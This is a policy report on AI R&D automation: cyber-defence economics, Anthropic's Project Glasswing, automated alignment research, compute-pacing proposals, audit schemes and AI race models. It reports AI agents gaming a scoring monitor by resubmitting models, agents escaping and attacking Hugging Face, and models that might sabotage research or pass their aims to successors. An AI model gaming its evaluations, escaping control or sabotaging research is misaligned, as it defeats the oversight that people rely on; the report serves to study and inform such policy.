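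*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, contains proposals based on this reasoning. Operation Patchlight would be a three-year national effort to give AI security tools and free compute to the defenders of critical infrastructure, who would use them to find and repair flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The Great Refactor would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of that code into Rust, a programming language that rules out whole classes of error.

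The Institute for Progress argues that better defences would allow faster progress. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. The institute argues that the US government would not have needed to restrict the model's deployment if important software had already been secure. Besides better defences, the institute wants tighter controls on chip exports and guidelines for managing the riskiest research.

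### Who pays for defence

CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* warns that AI will not help defenders automatically. Somebody has to pay for defensive work and carry it out, and firms do this willingly when they would bear the loss from an attack themselves. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents a well-known model of how much they should spend.

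Suppose a firm faces an expected loss *E* from an attack, which is the probability that the attack succeeds times the damage to the firm. In one of the two families of risk function that Gordon and Loeb studied, spending *z* dollars on protection lowers the expected loss to *E* × e^(−*kz*), where e is about 2.718 and *k* measures how well protection works. The firm wants its spending and its remaining loss to add up to as little as possible, so it stops when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

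*kE* × e^(−*kz*) = 1

If *m* stands for *kE*, the loss that the first dollar prevents, solving for *z* gives spending as a share of expected loss:

*z*/*E* = ln(*m*)/*m*

This share is zero if the first dollar prevents only a dollar of loss. It rises to a maximum of 1/e, or about 37%, when the first dollar prevents $2.72, then falls because good protection becomes cheap. If the first dollar prevents $10, the firm should spend only 23%. The best share also stays below 37% for Gordon and Loeb's other family of functions. It can be higher for functions outside the two families, so the 37% limit does not apply to all security spending.

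A firm with $10 million of its own expected loss will therefore spend at most $3.7 million, even if outsiders stand to lose another $100 million. *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) makes explicit that the model counts only the firm's own loss. If the firm spends the full $3.7 million, it lowers the probability of a successful attack by 63% and leaves outsiders with $36.8 million of expected loss. A firm that bore everyone's losses would spend $12.5 million and leave outsiders with $3.3 million. The additional $8.8 million would prevent about $37 million of loss, but most of that benefit would go to outsiders, who don't pay for it.

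The model also explains why some of the weakest systems stay weak. In the same family of functions, spending does little to protect a system that attackers would almost certainly break into anyway, so its owner may sensibly spend nothing. A hospital might decide not to spend money securing an old booking system for this reason, although its patients would much prefer that the hospital replace it.

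### Losses that nobody owns

The incentive is even weaker when the loss is spread over many users. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same free software library, and each faces an expected loss of $10,000 if an attacker breaks it. Together they have the same $10 million at stake as the firm above. A single firm facing all those losses would spend $3.7 million on protection, but the first dollar any one of the 1,000 firms spends saves it only about a quarter of a cent. Each firm therefore spends nothing and hopes somebody else will repair the library.

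Much of the internet runs on open-source code. wolfSSL, a free library that billions of devices use to encrypt their communications, contained a flaw that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The AI model Mythos Preview found the flaw, and the maintainers repaired it. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who would bear hardly any of the loss from an attack and earn nothing for preventing it.

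Disease surveillance also protects many people who don't pay for it. A town that tests its wastewater may detect an outbreak weeks early, but most of the people this protects live elsewhere. The Institute for Progress wants the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year, or about 24 cents per American, on an early-warning system. The system would sequence genetic material from travellers, wastewater and clinics, and use AI tools to search the results for unfamiliar threats. Individuals can't buy this protection separately, so the money has to come from taxes or charity.

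### Early access for defenders

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it first to defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). About 50 organisations took part at first. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more from over 15 countries would join, many of them power, water and healthcare organisations.

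Anthropic committed $100 million in credits for using the model, but the credits probably cost it much less because it set the prices itself. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* reports that the company also promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. At the $300,000 per post assumed earlier, that would employ about 13 people for a year. Anthropic therefore committed far more to finding flaws than to the people who repair them.

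In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large amount of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A partner bank used Mythos Preview to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

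Repairs to open-source software came much more slowly. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so they had time to write repairs. Companies that used Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership, since those companies were fixing their own code. That fits the economic argument, although the companies may also have had easier flaws to fix.

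By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. VulnCheck, a security company, gives a harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Its researcher Patrick Garrity noted that Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings but marked only 217 as fixed in its public ledger. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes.

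Dividing 217 by 37,966 makes the programme look worse than it is, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, and nearly two-thirds of the entries in the public ledger were less than two months old. Garrity's comparison over time is harder to dismiss, and he has evidence that the reports waste maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19 and judged the other six low severity.

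Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws he could trace to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. It could equally mean that maintainers fixed them in time, which is the purpose of the programme.

Anthropic's reviewers cannot keep up either. By October they had checked about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic then launched a free scanner that lets maintainers request a search and sort through the results themselves. This speeds up disclosure by giving more work to volunteers, who were already short of time. Paying maintainers, or paying others to write and test patches for them, might now prevent more harm than another search.

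OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. When it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it planned to use Daybreak to expand access to the model and loosen its cybersecurity safeguards. Operation Patchlight would be a larger public version of Glasswing and Daybreak.

The US government already has a 30-day early-access programme for new models, which gives defenders a chance to find and patch flaws before attackers can use the same capabilities. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) describes a June presidential memorandum that also committed the government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay". This commitment also has offensive uses, because the same staff may use the models to break into other countries' systems.

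### Cheaper safety research

AI can also do some of the research that makes AI systems safer. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley tested this with *automated alignment researchers*, AI agents that look for ways to correct unwanted behaviour in other models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten such behaviours, including deception, flattery and revealing private information.

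For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open-weight model, using one chip for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on several tests, and the agents used the scores to choose their next attempt. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The scoring program rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

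The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had not been trying to improve on and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

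Each agent cost about $4 an hour in Claude fees, while a human researcher earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $130, plus chips and monitoring, and one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200. But the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts, whereas the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The study still shows that agents can try many ideas cheaply when they can test which ones work.

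In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after full alignment training. This test is more useful because developers would need today's models to help align stronger ones, but it covered only failures that researchers already knew how to measure.

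Cheaper safety research reduces the imbalance between safety and capability only if the cost of capability research doesn't fall even more. Suppose AI makes each dollar of safety research 10 times as productive and each dollar of capability research 20 times as productive. If spending on both stays the same, safety research will advance faster, but each advance in capability will come with half as much safety work as before.

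There is evidence of rapid gains in both safety and capability research. The Institute for Progress cites an open-ended safety project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar time. It also cites a capability experiment in which Anthropic's models significantly outperformed people at speeding up the training of AI models. These results use different tasks and scores, so they can't show which kind of research is gaining faster. Safety takes a larger share of compute in Anthropic's AI-run research than in its research as a whole, but that partly reflects what the company chose to work on.

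Capability research probably gets better feedback than alignment research. Researchers can easily measure whether a program runs faster, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. Agents also sometimes cheat. The study's monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

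Honest agents could still produce research that is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research involves judgments that are hard to check, so the agents' work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer might then release a dangerous model because a large body of automated research appeared to show that it was safe. Automated researchers are most useful for known failures with good tests, and developing such tests for other failures would let them do more.

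### Attackers with the same tools

A model that can find a software flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. The attacker can exploit the flaw immediately, while the defender has to write a patch, test it and persuade users to install it. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that companies are already using Chinese open-weight models with abilities like those of Mythos, and attackers can download these models too.

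*Tipping the Scales* (2025) adds that AI's technical problems favour attackers who don't mind collateral damage. A hospital can't let an AI security agent act freely on its network if the agent might shut down the wrong machine, whereas a criminal whose equally unreliable agent makes a mistake may lose only a few hours of work.

Supporters of defensive use reply that the defender can have the better model. The Institute for Progress estimates that open-weight and Chinese models trail the best American ones by about eight months and that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months. On those figures, a defender with early access would have a tool about three times as capable as the one an attacker could download. The advantage would be less than twofold if the lag were just over four months, as in the Mozilla report.

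A better model doesn't help much if maintainers repair flaws too late. Between April and November, maintainers patched about 90 of the flaws reported by Anthropic per month. At that rate, they would take about four years to repair the 4,458 flaws without a known patch, even if Anthropic found no more. The true rate may be higher, because Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch, but it would have to be about six times the known rate for maintainers to clear the backlog in eight months.

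For serious flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes the flaw, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* explains that Anthropic made the change because other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. The shorter deadline may lead a company with a security team to work faster, but if a volunteer misses it, users will be exposed to a flaw that any attacker can read about.

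A more promising reply is that defenders can remove many flaws without finding them first. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects for code that outsiders could reach unnecessarily. The OpenSSH project, which makes a program for logging in to remote computers, then made about 20% of its code unreachable to people who had not logged in. Any flaws in that code, including undiscovered ones, became much harder for outsiders to exploit. The Great Refactor takes the same approach, since a safer programming language prevents many errors at once.

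The reply is much weaker for biological attacks. The Institute for Progress accepts that they are cheaper and quicker to prepare than defences, which depend on factories and physical equipment that AI can't build quickly. It notes that in tests up to mid-2025 AI had not significantly helped novices with the work of preparing such attacks, but it would rather start on defences before that changes. Software updates can't protect a population from a new virus, however, and the institute also wants Congress to restrict what people can buy by making DNA manufacturers screen their customers and orders.

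## The view that developers should move computing power to safety together

Safety research and capability research run on the same chips, so a developer can immediately do more safety research by doing less of something else. But if it does this alone, its rivals may release better models and win its customers, investors and researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* argues that this is why no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. Supporters of *pacing* (deliberately slowing frontier development to give safety work time) therefore want all frontier developers to move compute to safety together, under rules that outsiders can check.

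### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, rather than asking for an immediate slowdown.

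Dario Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. He reached this view because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to 12 months, more powerful agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

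The case for pacing depends on what researchers could do with the extra time. Amodei thinks they can learn a great deal about how AI goes wrong by studying today's models. He believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to improve alignment.

He proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access so they could check whether it followed its own safety rules. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

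Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but he said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would be a much smaller change. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 95% of the agents that escaped during the Hugging Face incident ran on an internal research model, so delaying public releases would not have stopped them.

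### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In 2023 OpenAI had already pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems more capable than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team assigned to this work, that the team had never received close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, after both team leaders resigned.

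The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of only the compute OpenAI had secured in 2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, that amount would be 1.25% of the total four years later. OpenAI did not regularly publish figures that would have let outsiders check whether the team was getting its share, and it faced no penalty for falling short. Newer proposals try to avoid these problems by basing the share on a developer's current compute and having auditors check it.

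### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the US government require each frontier developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% to do safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research. The safety minimum is several times the share that Anthropic measured.

If danger seemed close, the group would start with a simpler measure, a temporary pause in which developers used all their compute to serve customers. It also suggests an alternative to minimum shares, in which developers would automate their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own aims.

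An important drawback of a fixed share, which the AI Futures Project acknowledges, is that most of the extra time it provides comes while models are still relatively weak. That time would be more valuable later, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research.

Growth in compute adds to this problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying restraint, assumes that a developer's installed compute keeps growing whatever the developer does. Suppose a rule cut capability research from 66% of compute to 20% while total compute doubled every six months. After about ten months, capability research would have as much compute as it had before the rule, though still far less than it would have had without the rule. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead recommends a hard cap on the total compute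 that developers use for internal research, which wouldn't loosen automatically as they bought more chips.

The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a ceiling on risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government might require each company to keep the chance of existential catastrophe below 1% per month. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of catastrophe would reach 40% after 17 months and almost 60% after 30. A monthly ceiling would therefore have to fall if development took longer. It would also depend on estimates that nobody can test against experience, whereas an auditor can count chip-hours.

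Supporters also disagree about when to begin. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start around the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to start now, but all favour an immediate trial of milder measures. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes first defining the level of automated research that is likely to pose severe risks. If a developer exceeded that level, the government would give it incentives to move resources towards safety or wider use of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that even this would do more good than harm.

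### How auditors would check the shares

Dean and Larsen work out how a developer could show where its compute goes. Their scheme, published in November 2026, has five main parts:

1. The developer logs every computing job. For research, the log includes the job's owner, the type of chip, the hours, the code and the data, as well as any AI agents that the job started.
2. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip.
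3. AI classifiers and human reviewers separate capability research from other work, and the developer estimates how much compute was idle.
4. The developer publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method and estimated error. It also describes about 30 projects that it did not count as capability research, selected at random in proportion to their compute.
5. An outside auditor verifies the published figures.

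In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a developer without pacing uses 66% of its compute for capability research, including 2% that serves customers but also produces data for training new models. Another 19% serves customers without feeding back into training, 4% screens for misuse, 4% goes to other research and 7% is idle. With pacing, capability research falls to 20% and the share serving customers rises to 51%, so most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers. Other research could also grow, from 4% to 18% if idle compute and misuse screening kept their shares.

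A developer could understate its capability research by giving its newest chips too little weight. Suppose it uses 100,000 hours on new chips for capability research and another 100,000 on old chips to serve customers. If a new chip does three times as much work as an old one, capability research receives 75% of the compute. If the developer counts a new chip as only twice as powerful, the reported share falls to 67%. Dean and Larsen would require developers to publish their conversion rates so that outsiders could check them against the chips' known performance.

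The random sample would expose large deceptions more reliably than small ones. If a tenth of the compute labelled as other work went to capability research, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If that share were 2%, the sample would miss it more than half the time. Someone would also have to recognise the mislabelled project from the developer's own description.

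A developer could also cheat by paying another company to run experiments on chips that appear in no log. Dean and Larsen think auditors could achieve a 6% error with additional checks. If that means 6% of total compute, an audit would be accurate enough to enforce a cut in capability research from 66% to 20%, since a developer that hid the full 6% would still have only 26%. But it would be too inaccurate to enforce a near-total cut. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed minimum shares, capability research gets only 5%, so the same error could more than double it.

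Developers also need a reason to report honestly. Dean and Larsen would first put the figures in the safety framework that companies publish under California's frontier AI law, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability. They expect the liability to make chief executives check the figures more carefully, though it might not expose a conspiracy hidden from the company's leadership.

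### Whether customers or capability research should give up compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where the extra compute for safety should come from. His model starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with half of the compute in capability research. The danger at any moment, measured per month, is

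(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of running models at their present capability for a month, *k* is the danger from each further step in capability, *v* is the number of steps per month, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. At the ordinary 5% share, a month of safety research adds about 0.086 to *S*, which lowers all later danger by about 8%.

A developer that slows capability research still takes the same number of steps, so the danger from the steps themselves doesn't rise. It spends longer with models at each level, which adds risk, but researchers also have longer to learn, which reduces risk. In Gan's main scenario, the reduction is larger than the increase. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as he assumes, slowing down would by itself increase the danger.

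If customers give up compute instead, safety research speeds up and capability still arrives on schedule. For example, if customers' share falls from 45% to 35%, the value of their services falls by only 11.5%, because they give up the least valuable uses first. Safety research can then grow to almost 15% of compute. Its pace rises by only 36%, because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest has diminishing returns. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

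Better timing reportedly lowers the risk from 75% to 51% with the same loss of services. The developer starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research, then cuts that share back to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Safety knowledge is more useful when gained early because it reduces the danger of everything that follows. If the risk starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

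Gan takes the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, which also estimated that strict safety rules could cut the risk to 40%. He assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve the same reduction, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The large benefit therefore comes mostly from a prior judgment that extra time for safety research works very well. In the main scenario, he also assumes that safety knowledge stays just as useful for much more capable models and that the danger ends once AI surpasses human experts.

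Whether a developer should take compute from customers or from capability research depends on whether the research chips can serve customers once that research ends. If they can, slowing research delays a large amount of customer service, so taking compute from customers prevents about a third more danger for each unit of lost service. If they can't, delaying research loses less service, and taking compute from research prevents about a third more danger. The two options are equally effective when customers can use 63.5% of the developer's compute after capability research ends.

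If a developer already devotes most of its compute to capability research, each percentage point it takes away delays that research less. Gan finds that when research's share is above about 64%, the compute should come from research regardless of what customers could use later. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical developer is just above that level. Anthropic may be above it too, because paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026. But the rest includes free users and internal work as well as research, so its research share could be below the threshold.

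The table shows Gan's lowest estimates of the chance of catastrophe for three levels of sacrifice, starting from 75%. In the last two columns, the developer can slow capability research as well as take compute from customers.

| Loss of customer services | Customers alone give up compute | Research may slow, and its chips can later serve customers | Research may slow, but its chips cannot serve more customers |
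|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

The first row supports doing more safety research early, but gives little support for slowing capability research, which lowers the risk there by less than one percentage point. Slowing research matters much more in the other rows, where society accepts a larger loss of services. Gan's main result therefore supports only part of Amodei's proposal. The model also covers a single developer that obeys the rules and has no aims of its own. It represents rivals only as a 12-month limit on any delay, so it can't show whether competing companies would keep to an agreement.

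### Capability work under a safety label

A developer with a safety quota could relabel capability projects as safety research. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project proposes making developers publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and gives a developer a $30 million advantage if it stays secret. If rivals can copy the result immediately, the advantage might be worth only $2 million, and the developer would no longer want to run the experiment under the safety quota.

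Publication may also make safety research less relevant to the models people use, because researchers may avoid testing safety methods on a developer's best code if doing so would reveal it. The AI Futures Project would start with a 5% quota, let developers keep some secrets, such as a model's design, and raise the quota to perhaps 25% if the arrangement worked. Even then, the project assumes that the safety work would help capability as much as giving capability research another 5% of the developer's compute.

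Dean and Larsen avoid part of the problem by limiting capability research instead of requiring safety research. They count any project that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. An auditor then only has to decide whether a project would make models more capable, not whether it is good safety research. But developers would have less reason to do research that serves both purposes, including some of the most useful safety work.

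### Lost revenue

Investors have paid for rapid progress, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models. A company that stopped improving its models might lose customers quickly. But a slowdown shared by all developers would also hold back the rivals those customers might switch to, and serving customers would bring in money immediately. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the compute available for serving customers more than doubles.

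Extra capacity is valuable only if people want to buy it. Gan cites Anthropic's statement that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, which suggests that Anthropic could sell at least some of the freed capacity. Anthropic also warned that if its needs changed, it might be left with poorly suited infrastructure. A slowdown would therefore probably be less expensive in its first months than later, when customers began to want models that developers hadn't built.

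### Rivals outside the agreement

An agreement among a few American developers leaves everyone else free to keep advancing capability. A US law could cover domestic rivals, but it would not bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods.

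ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. Limits on American developers' compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding back finished models would shrink it even less, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. ChinaTalk also argues that any revenue American companies lost would not necessarily go to Chinese ones.

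These estimates make a short slowdown more plausible than the slogan about winning the race suggests. But they also mean that American companies acting alone could gain only about a year, the lower end of the "year or two" that Amodei hopes for. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Its collapse would be more dangerous, though, because countries would have built up large stocks of chips that they could suddenly turn to capability research.

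### Agreements between competitors

American competition law may prevent developers from arranging a slowdown privately. The Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors that limit trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat an agreement to pace development as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Another law shields some joint research but offers only partial protection. Amodei himself calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

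The risk depends on what companies agree to do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists options ranging from testing each other's models and reporting accidents to pooling compute and pausing development together. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an arrangement for sharing safety information. An agreement to pause would be riskier because customers would have to wait longer for better products.

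Developers could reply that a minimum share for customers would increase the supply of existing models, whereas a typical cartel reduces supply to raise prices. This argument might not satisfy a court, because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly also weaken competition. Felstead adds that the possibility of a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if the companies would win. He proposes clearer guidance from regulators and new legal exemptions for safety work. A statute that imposed the same limits on every developer would reduce the legal risk further, since companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with their rivals.

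Legislation would also help with the objection that equal cuts could make it easier for a leading company to keep its position, whatever its motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives drive developers towards dangerous choices, but he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Amodei (2026) followed his first essay with principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei presents these principles as a minimum. Mowshowitz thinks the standards Anthropic sets for itself are still badly inadequate.

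A public authority could also abuse its power over the pace of development. The AI Futures Project worries that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. The project sees less danger in compute shares, because the same percentage would apply to every frontier developer and favouritism would be easier to detect.

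## Does competition make developers spend less on safety?

The case for a coordinated slowdown rests on the claim that competition keeps a developer from being careful on its own. Several formal models support this claim, and Anthropic has given competition as its reason for weakening a safety promise. But the claim is hard to test because all of today's frontier developers have rivals. A company that spends little on safety might spend just as little without them.

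### The first race model

The formal argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster.

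Suppose the teams know one another's skill and consider losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. The leading team then can't choose a safety level higher than its lead without risking defeat. If it is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can win by choosing anything below 0.2, and it will, because even a small chance of success is better than losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If each team considered a rival's safe system half as good as its own, the leader could choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

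More teams usually mean a narrower lead. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second by a third on average when there are two teams, and by a sixth when there are five. The average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. That chance also depends on how much the teams dislike losing to each other. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

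### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Safety makes a catastrophe less likely if the firm wins the race, but it slows the firm down and so lowers its chance of winning. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them.

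A simpler race with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The winner gains a prize of 1 unless its AGI causes a catastrophe, in which case every firm loses 1. The probability of catastrophe, *p*, equals the share of resources that the winner put into speed. If *n* firms are equally matched, each can expect

(1 − *p*)/*n* − *p*

As more firms join, the first term shrinks because each firm is less likely to win, but the second doesn't, because a catastrophe harms every firm no matter which one causes it. With five firms, *p* settles at about 27% and each firm expects to lose 0.12, so all five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that dropped out would expect to lose 0.26, because it would give up its chance of the prize and still face a 26% risk from the other four. It therefore stays in the race. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*,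 Dziuda explained the firms' reasoning the same way: "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The next table shows how the chance of catastrophe depends on the firms' resources in this simpler race. Firms discount the future by 5% a year. A firm that put everything into speed would take an average of 20 years to reach AGI with ordinary resources, or two years with ten times the resources.

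| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe, ordinary resources | Chance of catastrophe, ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 30.8% |

Here, the effect of extra resources depends on whether there are fewer or more than three firms. With one or two firms, each expects to gain from AGI and wants it soon, so it has a reason to spend on speed. Extra resources bring AGI sooner anyway, so firms have less need to hurry and can put a larger share into safety. With more than three firms, each expects to lose from AGI and would like to postpone it, which is a reason to hold back. Extra resources weaken that reason, because AGI will now come soon whatever one firm does. Beating rivals then matters more, so firms shift resources to speed.

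Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal in their model, so a limit on computing power could make a race between many firms safer but a race between two more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Nobody knows the critical number of competitors for the real industry, because it depends on the size of the prize, the harm a catastrophe would do to each firm and how well safety spending works.

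The model also implies that a firm can make its rivals slow down by credibly committing to go slowly itself, though the effect may be small. In the simpler race with two firms, if one cut its speed share from 23.9% to 15%, the other would cut its own only to 23.2%. A careful company could reasonably doubt that going slowly would slow its rivals much.

The race models describe competition for one large prize, with the risk of one large disaster. For ordinary errors that customers notice, Tsoy's model gave the opposite result: competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. The race models also assume that every dollar spent on safety is a dollar less for speed, which leaves out training that makes an AI model both safer and more useful.

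### When both sides would rather stop

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, disputes a description people often give of the AI race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If the AI race were one, each side would want to break any agreement to stop.

Suppose winning is worth *W*, losing costs *W*, and a catastrophe costs both sides *D*. If *q* is the probability that the winner loses control of its AI, a side that builds alone can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. If neither builds, both get zero. Building alone is therefore worthwhile only if

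*q* < *W*/(*W* + *D*)

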